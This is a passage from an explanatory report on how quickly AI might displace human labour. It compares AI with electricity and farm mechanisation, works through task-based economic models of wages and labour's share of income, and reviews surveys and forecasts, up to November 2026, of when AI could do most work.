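Electricity took about as long. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in Manhattan in 1882, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electricity supplied only about 5% of the energy that factories used. By the early 1920s, electric motors drove just over half of factory machinery. The delay had more to do with the cost of rebuilding factories to suit electric motors and the difficulty of retraining workers and managers than with the motors themselves.

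Deming uses the 45-year average to suggest that AI might take another four decades to spread, if its founding breakthroughs came between 2014 and 2017. This inference is weak because the average covers countries at every level of wealth and measures how long a technology takes to arrive, which is little guide to how quickly it then replaces workers. The average also comes mostly from technologies that needed new machines, cables or buildings, whereas firms can start using much AI software over their existing connections and have adopted it far faster than they did electricity.

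### Change within one working life

Speed matters because retirement can shrink an occupation only so fast. Suppose people work for 45 years, an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age, and the total workforce stays the same size. If no young people join the occupation, one in 45 of the original workers retires each year, so it takes 22.5 years to halve. A faster decline forces some people out in mid-career. The table shows what happens to 100 workers when half their jobs disappear.

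| Time for half the jobs to go | Workers who reach retirement | Workers forced out before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 89 | 0 |
| 20 years | 44 | 6 |
| 10 years | 22 | 28 |
| 5 years | 11 | 39 |

If an occupation of 100 people with 45-year careers loses half its jobs over 40 years, enough people retire that it can still hire 39 young people. The American farming share took 40 years to fall from 50% to 25%. Even when the tractor helped cut farming's share of employment by 70% in 30 years, retirement alone could have cut it by 67%. Some young people did go into farming, so more adults had to leave than this implies, though a growing workforce also lowered the share without anyone leaving.

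If displacement takes ten years, more than half of the lost jobs belong to people who would otherwise have kept working. Like the telephone operators, these people lose their jobs mid-career, many at an age when retraining costs the most. Young people have trouble too, because a student who picks a profession at 18 may not start work in it until 24, when more than half of the change has already happened.

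This assumes that only one occupation is shrinking. Young women in the 1930s who could not become telephone operators became typists, and farmers' sons went to work in factories. If typing, bookkeeping and customer service all halve in the same ten years, none of them has openings for people who can't find work in the others, and school-leavers compete with the 28 in every 100 workers who have just lost their jobs.

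## Economic models of AI taking over work

Economists who model why labour left farming assume that workers have other work to move into. Economists who study AI cannot assume this, because AI may spread through shops, offices and laboratories at the same time. Most of them therefore divide the economy into tasks instead of sectors, and work out which tasks people would still do more cheaply than machines.

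### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard version in 2018. In it, output comes from many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, use a version that looks like this in simplified form:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

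yᵢ = aᵢℓᵢ + bᵢkᵢ

Y is output, and yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. ℓᵢ is the labour used on the task, and kᵢ is the capital, meaning machines and computers. A unit of labour can do aᵢ of the task, and a unit of capital can do bᵢ. ωᵢ is the task's share of spending at the start. Firms use labour or capital for each task, whichever is cheaper, so a task passes to machines once they can do it for less than workers. σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1, each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes.

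Suppose σ is 1 and an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of all spending. People do six of the tasks and machines do four, so the labour share of income is 60%. Output is 1,000 coins a week and each worker earns 6 coins. AI then takes over two of the six tasks that people did.

| | Tasks people do | Output | Labour share of income | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
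| Before AI | 6 of 10 | 1,000 | 60% | 6 |
| AI takes two tasks and saves little | 4 of 10 | 1,100 | 40% | 4.40 |
| AI takes two tasks and saves a lot | 4 of 10 | 1,500 | 40% | 6 |
| The same, and two new tasks arise | 6 of 10 | 1,500 | 60% | 9 |

In this example, displacement cuts the labour share to 40% whether AI is much cheaper than the workers or only slightly cheaper. The productivity effect raises pay, because cheaper tasks increase output and make the remaining human work more valuable. Output has to rise by half to keep pay where it was. If AI is only slightly cheaper, workers lose more than a quarter of their pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so".

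In the last row, two new tasks that people do best take the place of two old ones that machines did, and labour's share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, in figures that Korinek and colleagues use, that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but offset only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. At that later rate, the example would gain only one new task, and the labour share would settle at 50%.

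### New kinds of jobs since 1940

The best-known evidence for new tasks comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), in which the economist David Autor and colleagues compared the job titles that the US Census Bureau listed in different decades. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

Counting new job titles probably overstates how much of the work was new. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. But their list also includes sommeliers, whom the agencies did not recognise before 2010, although restaurants had long employed them. The new jobs also tend to go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson note that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

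People did most of the new work that appeared after 1940 because the machines of the time could not do it. Before modern AI, programmers had to spell out every step a computer took, and nobody could do that for skills people learn only by experience. Computers therefore could not take over a new kind of job until someone understood it well enough to write down the rules.

AI can learn from examples instead, so it may catch up with people in new work much sooner, though people may keep a head start because a new job offers few examples at first. But new tasks raise the labour share only while people do them more cheaply than AI. If AI also did the two new tasks in the table, the labour share would stay at 40%, even if the census added more new job titles.

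### Bottlenecks

If σ is below 1, an economy needs some of every task and cannot easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another. The scarce tasks become bottlenecks, and spending shifts towards them as everything else gets cheaper. The economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. One of his examples, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a seal failed. Office work has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

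Suppose machines do seven of ten equally important tasks, people do the other three, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. If each machine task comes to cost a sixteenth as much as a human task, the economy uses four times as much of it as of a human task and spends a quarter as much on it. The table shows the results for different relative costs, with all work measured in the hours a person would need to do it.

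| Cost of a machine's task compared with a human one | Machines' share of all work done | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 70% | 30% |
| A quarter | 82% | 46% |
| A sixteenth | 90% | 63% |
| A hundredth | 96% | 81% |

Machines do most of the work in every row, yet labour gets well over half of the income in the last two. Labour loses when machines first take over a task at about the cost of a worker, and gains as those machines get cheaper. A forecaster who expected labour's share of income to fall to half at about the same time as machines reached half of the work could be wrong by decades.

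The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 2, people would buy so much more of what machines made cheap that a larger share of spending would go to machines. With machines at a sixteenth of the cost, labour would get less than 3% of income.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for this pattern in American data. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and then took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, machines would have been doing about 80% of the tasks by 2023, but labour still received 58% of the income. In computer and electronics manufacturing, machines did more than 85% of the tasks and labour received 54% of the income in 2017. In retail, machines did about half the tasks and labour received 74% of the income.

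The income figures come from official statistics, but the task figures are much weaker. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but this minimum drops to 0.1 points if tasks passed to machines at only half the rate ChatGPT reported.

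Spending on computers is better evidence for weak links, because it doesn't rely on anyone's list of tasks. Computers' share of business income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to about 3%. Firms use vastly more computing power than they did then, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown.

Weak links also limit how much output can grow. Jones and Tonetti imagine machines that do half of today's paid work, worth a third of national output, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. With 0.5 it rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples. This calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the gains would be larger if the displaced workers found useful work in other tasks.

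Their choice of 0.3 draws on studies of how easily firms have replaced workers with capital in the past. Most of these studies imply a σ below 1, but they mostly cover machines with narrow uses. AI that could switch between tasks as people do might change which inputs firms can substitute for one another.

### When AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies the task model he helped develop to an economy in which AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work. He assumes that each kind of work takes a finite amount of compute (computing capacity) and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

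Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. An economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but not without more bottleneck work. In the model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, because a growing economy needs more of it than a fixed number of people can supply. People may still do some of it alongside AI, and may keep parts of the supplementary work to themselves.

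Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute it would take to replace them. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. The labour share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If replacing everyone would take 1,000 units and the economy has 1,000, labour gets half. With 9,000 units it gets 10%, and with 99,000 it gets 1%. Total wages are the same in all three cases, but the economy is 50 times larger in the last than in the first.

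Labour's share therefore falls to half when the amount of compute equals what would be needed to replace the whole workforce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the equivalent of one person at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. With 8 billion people, capacity would have to grow by a factor of between 8,000 and 8 million before labour's share fell to half. This range is too wide to give a date. The capacity figure is also a few years old, and doing someone's job may take far more or far less computing than a brain does.

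Wages do not collapse in this model because people could still produce things as they did before AI. A small group of workers who did so would earn what they used to, so in a competitive market workers as a whole must earn at least that much. The argument assumes that nothing else is scarce. It can fail if people and AI also compete for land or energy, and human workers could then end up more like horses, whose work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

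Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a gloomier result in a 2024 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the build-up of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. But if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, and machines reach it, wages collapse.

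These two results differ less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without compute. Before AI can do everything, pay may rise far above that level for people whose work is still a bottleneck, then drop when AI can do their last remaining task.

How sudden the drop is depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, AI takes over work gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If compute is plentiful but no one has yet found a method for automating the work, firms can switch to AI as soon as someone does, and Restrepo expects sudden losses for some workers and temporary windfalls for others.

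### The last few tasks

The two sides use similar equations and disagree mainly about whether there will still be essential tasks that AI cannot do at an affordable cost. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines never take over 5% of tasks, but their productivity at the rest grows without limit. Because σ is below 1, nearly all income eventually goes to the people doing that 5%. If machines can do the last 5% too, Restrepo's result applies and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

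*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges Restrepo on physical work. If machines can never do one essential physical task, and physical work as a whole keeps a fixed share of spending, labour keeps that share permanently. If the share were 30%, labour would be well below half but far above zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead proposes checking AI's work as the last human task. It argues that an economy full of unchecked AI work would produce things that look valuable but are not.

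Restrepo answers both kinds of objection in advance. He argues that computers can control machines that do physical work, and that enough compute may make up for whatever AI lacks. He also asks whether parents would refuse their sick child a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. It is less persuasive for checking and approving work, since a company or a court may insist on a person who can take the blame, however good the AI is.

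Some economists expect AI to raise output by only 4% by 2040, while some AI researchers expect enormous growth within years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that weak links explain much of this gap. The idea goes back at least to a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which showed that bottlenecks could hold back growth even if AI did most tasks, but that growth could explode if AI did all of them, including research.

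Both sides could be right about different periods. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in about 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Labour's share of income could therefore hold up for decades while machines took over most tasks, and a forecaster who extended that trend would fail to predict its eventual fall.

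### Office workers who need other jobs

Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, use the task model for a shorter period, up to the start of 2030. They divide American workers into two groups. The first group works in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of workers. AI can take over some of their tasks. It does not directly affect the other group, which includes builders, drivers and care assistants. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in that second group.

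The study compares three scenarios but does not estimate how likely each one is. The table shows pay and output relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's former tasks done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
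| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls below half when AI is involved in only 30% of the tasks people used to do. Jones and Tonetti describe the opposite in the past, when labour kept over half of income while machines did most of the tasks. Labour's share falls below half this early mainly because it starts at only 60%, and AI takes over more than a quarter of labour's work in a few years, before falling costs can shift much spending back to human tasks. The scenario also assumes that no new tasks arise.

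Something similar to the farming rule applies to cognitive work in this scenario. Cognitive jobs fall from about 60% of the labour force to about 47% in three and a half years. The share of English and Welsh men in farming took about 75 years to fall by as much. But unemployment is so high that about 53% of employed people are in cognitive work, so whether its share has fallen below half depends on whether the total includes the unemployed.

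Moving between the two groups is hard. In American surveys from 2010 to 2019, only 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work took jobs outside those occupations. For managers and professionals, the figure was 10%. The study assumes that moving would be harder still if many people were looking for work at once, though nobody has good evidence on this because AI has not yet displaced that many people.

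In the extreme scenario, anyone who watched only wages or only unemployment could miss most of the damage. If cognitive pay adjusted immediately, it would end up 42% lower, but unemployment would be slightly lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, 24% of cognitive workers would have no job, but those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI.

Average pay also depends on whether capital keeps pace with automation. In the extreme scenario, pay ends up 9% lower than without AI if investors are slow to supply more capital, and 30% higher if they supply as much as firms want at the usual return.

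The study probably understates the cost of changing occupation, because workers in its model earn full pay as soon as they enter a new one. A laid-off lawyer who retrains as an electrician would be unlikely to start on an experienced electrician's wage.

### Which part of a job goes first

Counting tasks can't show what will happen to pay in a particular occupation. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work that computers could take over. Over roughly four decades, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their numbers rose by 175%.

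Autor and Thompson explain this by how much expertise the automated tasks required. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them with the difficult problems, so fewer people were qualified for the job and those who were could earn more. Scanners and stock systems took over the hardest part of an inventory clerk's job, keeping track of stock and prices, and left mostly counting and shelving, which many more people could do.

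They found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by the specialised vocabulary in task descriptions. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations where the required expertise rose. An occupation can therefore grow because machines have taken over its most skilled tasks, so rising employment doesn't show that AI has had no effect on it.

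This theory covers jobs that AI partly takes over. Autor and Thompson also describe a future in which machines make most human expertise worthless, where the distinction would no longer protect anyone. They worry about how a democracy would work if most adults could not earn a living from their labour.

### Work that AI cannot or may not do

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will move into directing and checking AI. He and Sayash Kapoor hold a view they call "AI as normal technology", that AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan applies this view to jobs in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, published in AI as Normal Technology.

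Narayanan's main example is software. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver a product they can take responsibility for. AI has sped up the coding, but he says this was only about a third of the work. The work of deciding and delivering has not shrunk and may be growing. He compares the engineers of the future to crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting.

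Some of the obstacles are technical. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving the same answer twice and indicating when an answer is likely to be wrong, rose by only five or ten percentage points. There are also legal obstacles, because regulations often forbid uses of AI that would otherwise be productive, in many cases for good reasons. Narayanan expects these regulations to change only gradually.

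The legal obstacles could protect some jobs even under Restrepo's assumptions. A law requiring human judges would keep them employed however good AI becomes. Such obstacles are partly a matter of choice, and Narayanan argues that people should refuse to let AI own and run companies.

The economic case is less secure. Directing and checking are weak links only while AI is worse at them than people. Narayanan expects people who use AI to stay ahead of AI working alone, but says this might not last forever. His view is best read as a forecast of a long gap between a capability threshold and a deployment threshold. It gives less reason to expect that people will always have work.

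### How AI differs from farm machinery

Cognitive occupations now employ well over half of all workers in the United States, as farming once did in most countries, so AI does not stand out for the number of jobs it could affect. It differs more from farm machinery in where displaced workers can go. People who left farming could work in factories, shops and offices, which farm machines did not mechanise. The same AI system can write software, answer customers and draft contracts, so it can reduce the need for people in many growing sectors at once.

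American farming shows what could happen to labour's share of income if workers had no other sectors to move to. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures, labour got only about 34% of farm income in 2021. This hardly affected the national labour share, because almost everyone worked in sectors where labour got more. If AI similarly lowered labour's share in most sectors, the national share would fall too.

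Demand for what AI produces also has no obvious limit like the one Engel's law describes for food. Narayanan estimates that employment in software engineering has grown about 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, even though each generation of tools made programmers several times more productive. When programming tasks got cheaper, customers wanted far more software, and every program still needed people to write it.

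Unlimited demand protects jobs only as long as people do part of the work. If AI could do every step, customers could order 100 times as much software without anyone hiring another engineer.

AI is also taking over work in a different order from farm machines. Those machines replaced physical labour, and many workers or their children moved into jobs that relied more on talking, writing and calculating. AI is advancing fastest in those jobs, while much physical work remains hard to mechanise. Jones and Tonetti think people may keep rewiring old buildings, teaching kindergarten and calming patients with dementia for several decades.

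Physical jobs may be safe from automation only temporarily. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. In their extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations ends up a third higher than it would have been without AI, which would give firms a strong reason to develop robots for that work.

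## Surveys and forecasts of when AI will do most work

Forecasters have given dates between 2027 and 2116 for AI that could do all or nearly all human work. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from the wording of the questions. Most forecasters have predicted when AI will reach a given level of capability, and very few have predicted when it will do most of the work or when most adults will no longer have jobs.

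### Half of all paid tasks

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the forecast closest to the farming rule. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 complete responses. The survey defined "human tasks" as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. The table converts their median answers into dates.

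| Share of paid tasks AI could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2023 | 2028 | 2046 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 99% | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |

The median forecast is 40 years later for nearly all of the tasks than for half of them. A forecast of when AI will be able to do everything is therefore a poor guide to when it will pass the halfway mark.

Even within this survey, the date when AI could do half of the tasks depends on how the question is asked. Respondents also estimated what share of tasks AI could do at fixed dates, and their medians were 21.5% in 2018, 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. Those estimates would put the date in about 2025 or 2026, two or three years earlier than in the table. The method of combining answers changes the date more. The median respondent expected AI to reach half of the tasks in 10 years, but the mean was 22 years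 because a minority gave much longer times.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work, but they asked about what would be feasible rather than what would be deployed, and set no limit on what the AI could cost. They also counted unique tasks rather than hours. Driving a lorry might count as one task however many people do it, so half of the tasks could take up much more or much less than half of all working hours.

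Another survey, run in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, a database of what current occupations require. Like Karnofsky's 2016 list, this definition leaves out any new tasks that people take up later.

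### All tasks or all occupations

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues asked different respondents what looks like the same question in two ways.

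In all, 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

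The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

AI Impacts had already found the same pattern in the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

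| Survey | 50% chance that AI could do all tasks | 50% chance that AI could do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who were asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

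The last explanation seems plausible, because people usually say an occupation has disappeared when employers stop hiring people to do it. If many respondents read the question this way, 2116 is partly a forecast of deployment, and nobody can tell how much of the 69 years they meant as a lag between ability and use.

The gap is also much smaller for early dates. The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of AI that could do all tasks by 2027, and the same chance for all occupations by 2037, ten years later. For occupations, the probability then takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year. Small differences in beliefs about the distant future can therefore change the 50% date greatly. A five-point change would shift it by about a decade, compared with two or three years for tasks, where the probability rises by two points a year.

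Answers to both questions also depended on whether respondents were asked for probabilities or years. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. For all tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

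To turn individual answers into one date, analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's three estimates and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement. A forecaster who cites 2047 is relying on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' opinions.

Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work among the jobs they expected to be automated last, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Computing is their own field, and one of those where AI has since advanced fastest.

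### The forecasts of November 2026

The earliest dates now come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The range covers the views of six authors and, unlike the survey figures, doesn't represent a wider population of experts.

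They also describe this AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so the forecast seems to leave out much physical work and cover less than AI Impacts' "every task". But it requires a higher level of skill, because AI Impacts compared machines with human workers in general rather than with the best experts.

All six authors also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. An AI company reaches this point roughly when it would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. People could still be useful then, because the comparison leaves out AI and people working together.

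Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They then extended several trends, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work, and most of these trends put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

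Such forecasts can change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. By November the three forecasters expected AI to outdo human researchers in 2027, which is earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for coding. METR's estimate was important new evidence, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Because the forecast moved this much in response to one uncertain estimate, it could move back.

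The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that also covers many sceptics.

### Economists on what would follow

Economists expect much less to happen to jobs, even if AI advances quickly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public, and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. It separates what AI can do from what happens to the economy by asking for forecasts under three scenarios for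 2030:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

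An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario therefore resembles Karnofsky's capability threshold, although "most tasks" leaves open how to weight them. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

The economists then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in 2025. They expect it to be 59.2% in 2050 with slow progress, 57% with moderate progress and 55% with rapid progress, according to HCAMag, a trade magazine that took the figures from the study's tables. An ageing population would lower participation anyway. AI accounts for about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or around 10 million jobs.

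According to the median economist, AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 would leave participation 20 years later only about four percentage points lower than AI that is just a capable assistant. But the economists' uncertainty is wide, with a 10th percentile of 45.5% for the rapid scenario.

In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who are employed also falls close to half. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the economists' forecast of 6% unemployment in 2050. If 55% of adults are in the labour force and 6% of those are unemployed, about 52% of adults have jobs, down from about 60% in 2025. This figure is rough because it combines two medians, and AI accounts for only a few percentage points of the fall.

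These forecasts depend on firms taking a long time to use AI, or on people finding plenty of work that AI still does worse. Both are possible, since Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay AI's use, and the scenario stops short of AI that can do everything. The forecasts would be much harder to defend if AI kept improving after 2030 until people did little work better than AI.

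Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run effects mainly because they expect different things from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the argument about jobs unsettled.

### Economists who expect slow change

The lowest forecasts come from economists who doubt that firms can profitably automate many tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 studies that use the same formula to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital). As Karger and colleagues summarise them, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect it to add 0.5–1.3 points. Over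 ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% on Acemoglu's estimate and 5–14% on Aghion and Bunel's.

Acemoglu argues that most of the tasks AI could affect are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. He was judging the AI of 2024, and his view has become harder to defend as models have improved. But a forecast of what AI can do still can't be turned directly into a forecast of its economic effects, because "so-so" automation adds little to output however many tasks it covers.

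Macroeconomists had not changed their short-term outlook much by the end of November 2026, weeks after the AI Futures Project published its new dates. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that they expected growth to continue. They most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause.

In July 2026, hundreds of economists signed an open letter warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could put many people out of work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They were warning of a possibility, so they could still agree with the medians in Karger and colleagues' survey.

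### Forecasts by type of threshold

A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. A commenter who offered to bet against this wanted the total to include any new knowledge jobs that arise, which could decide the bet.

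Americans' expectations fall between those of the economists and the AI Futures Project. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults, the median answers fit their "substantial" scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030. Karger and colleagues cite a more extreme warning from 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

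The table sorts the main forecasts by what they predict. A single year is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance.

| Type | Source of forecast | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 164 conference attendees, 2018 (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | AI could do half of paid tasks | 2028 |
| Capability | The same 164 | AI could do 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Capability | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
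| Capability | 774 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Capability | Six forecasters, 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Deployment | Forecast on Astral Codex Ten | AI does half of knowledge jobs | 50% chance within ten years of being able to do 90% |
| Income | US adults (Korinek and colleagues) | Labour share of income | About 56% in 2030, implied by their answers |
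| Employment | US adults (Korinek and colleagues) | Jobs in cognitive occupations | Down 4% by 2030 |
| Employment | Economists (Karger and colleagues) | Participation if AI progress is rapid | 55% in 2050 |
| Employment | Dario Amodei, 2025 | Unemployment | Could reach 10–20% by 2030 |

Forecasts of when AI could do all or nearly all work span almost 90 years. Part of this spread comes from the age of the surveys, since the 2018 and 2023 respondents had not seen recent models. But the 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same survey in the same year, so a change in the question's wording can move the date by more than many forecasters disagree with each other.

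The income and employment forecasts give levels at fixed dates, and none of the central estimates falls below half. Someone could accept both the AI Futures Project's odds for 2027 and the economists' forecast of 55% participation in 2050 without contradiction, provided they expected a very long lag between capable AI and its effects on jobs.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions by several groups, along with Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to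 18 months.

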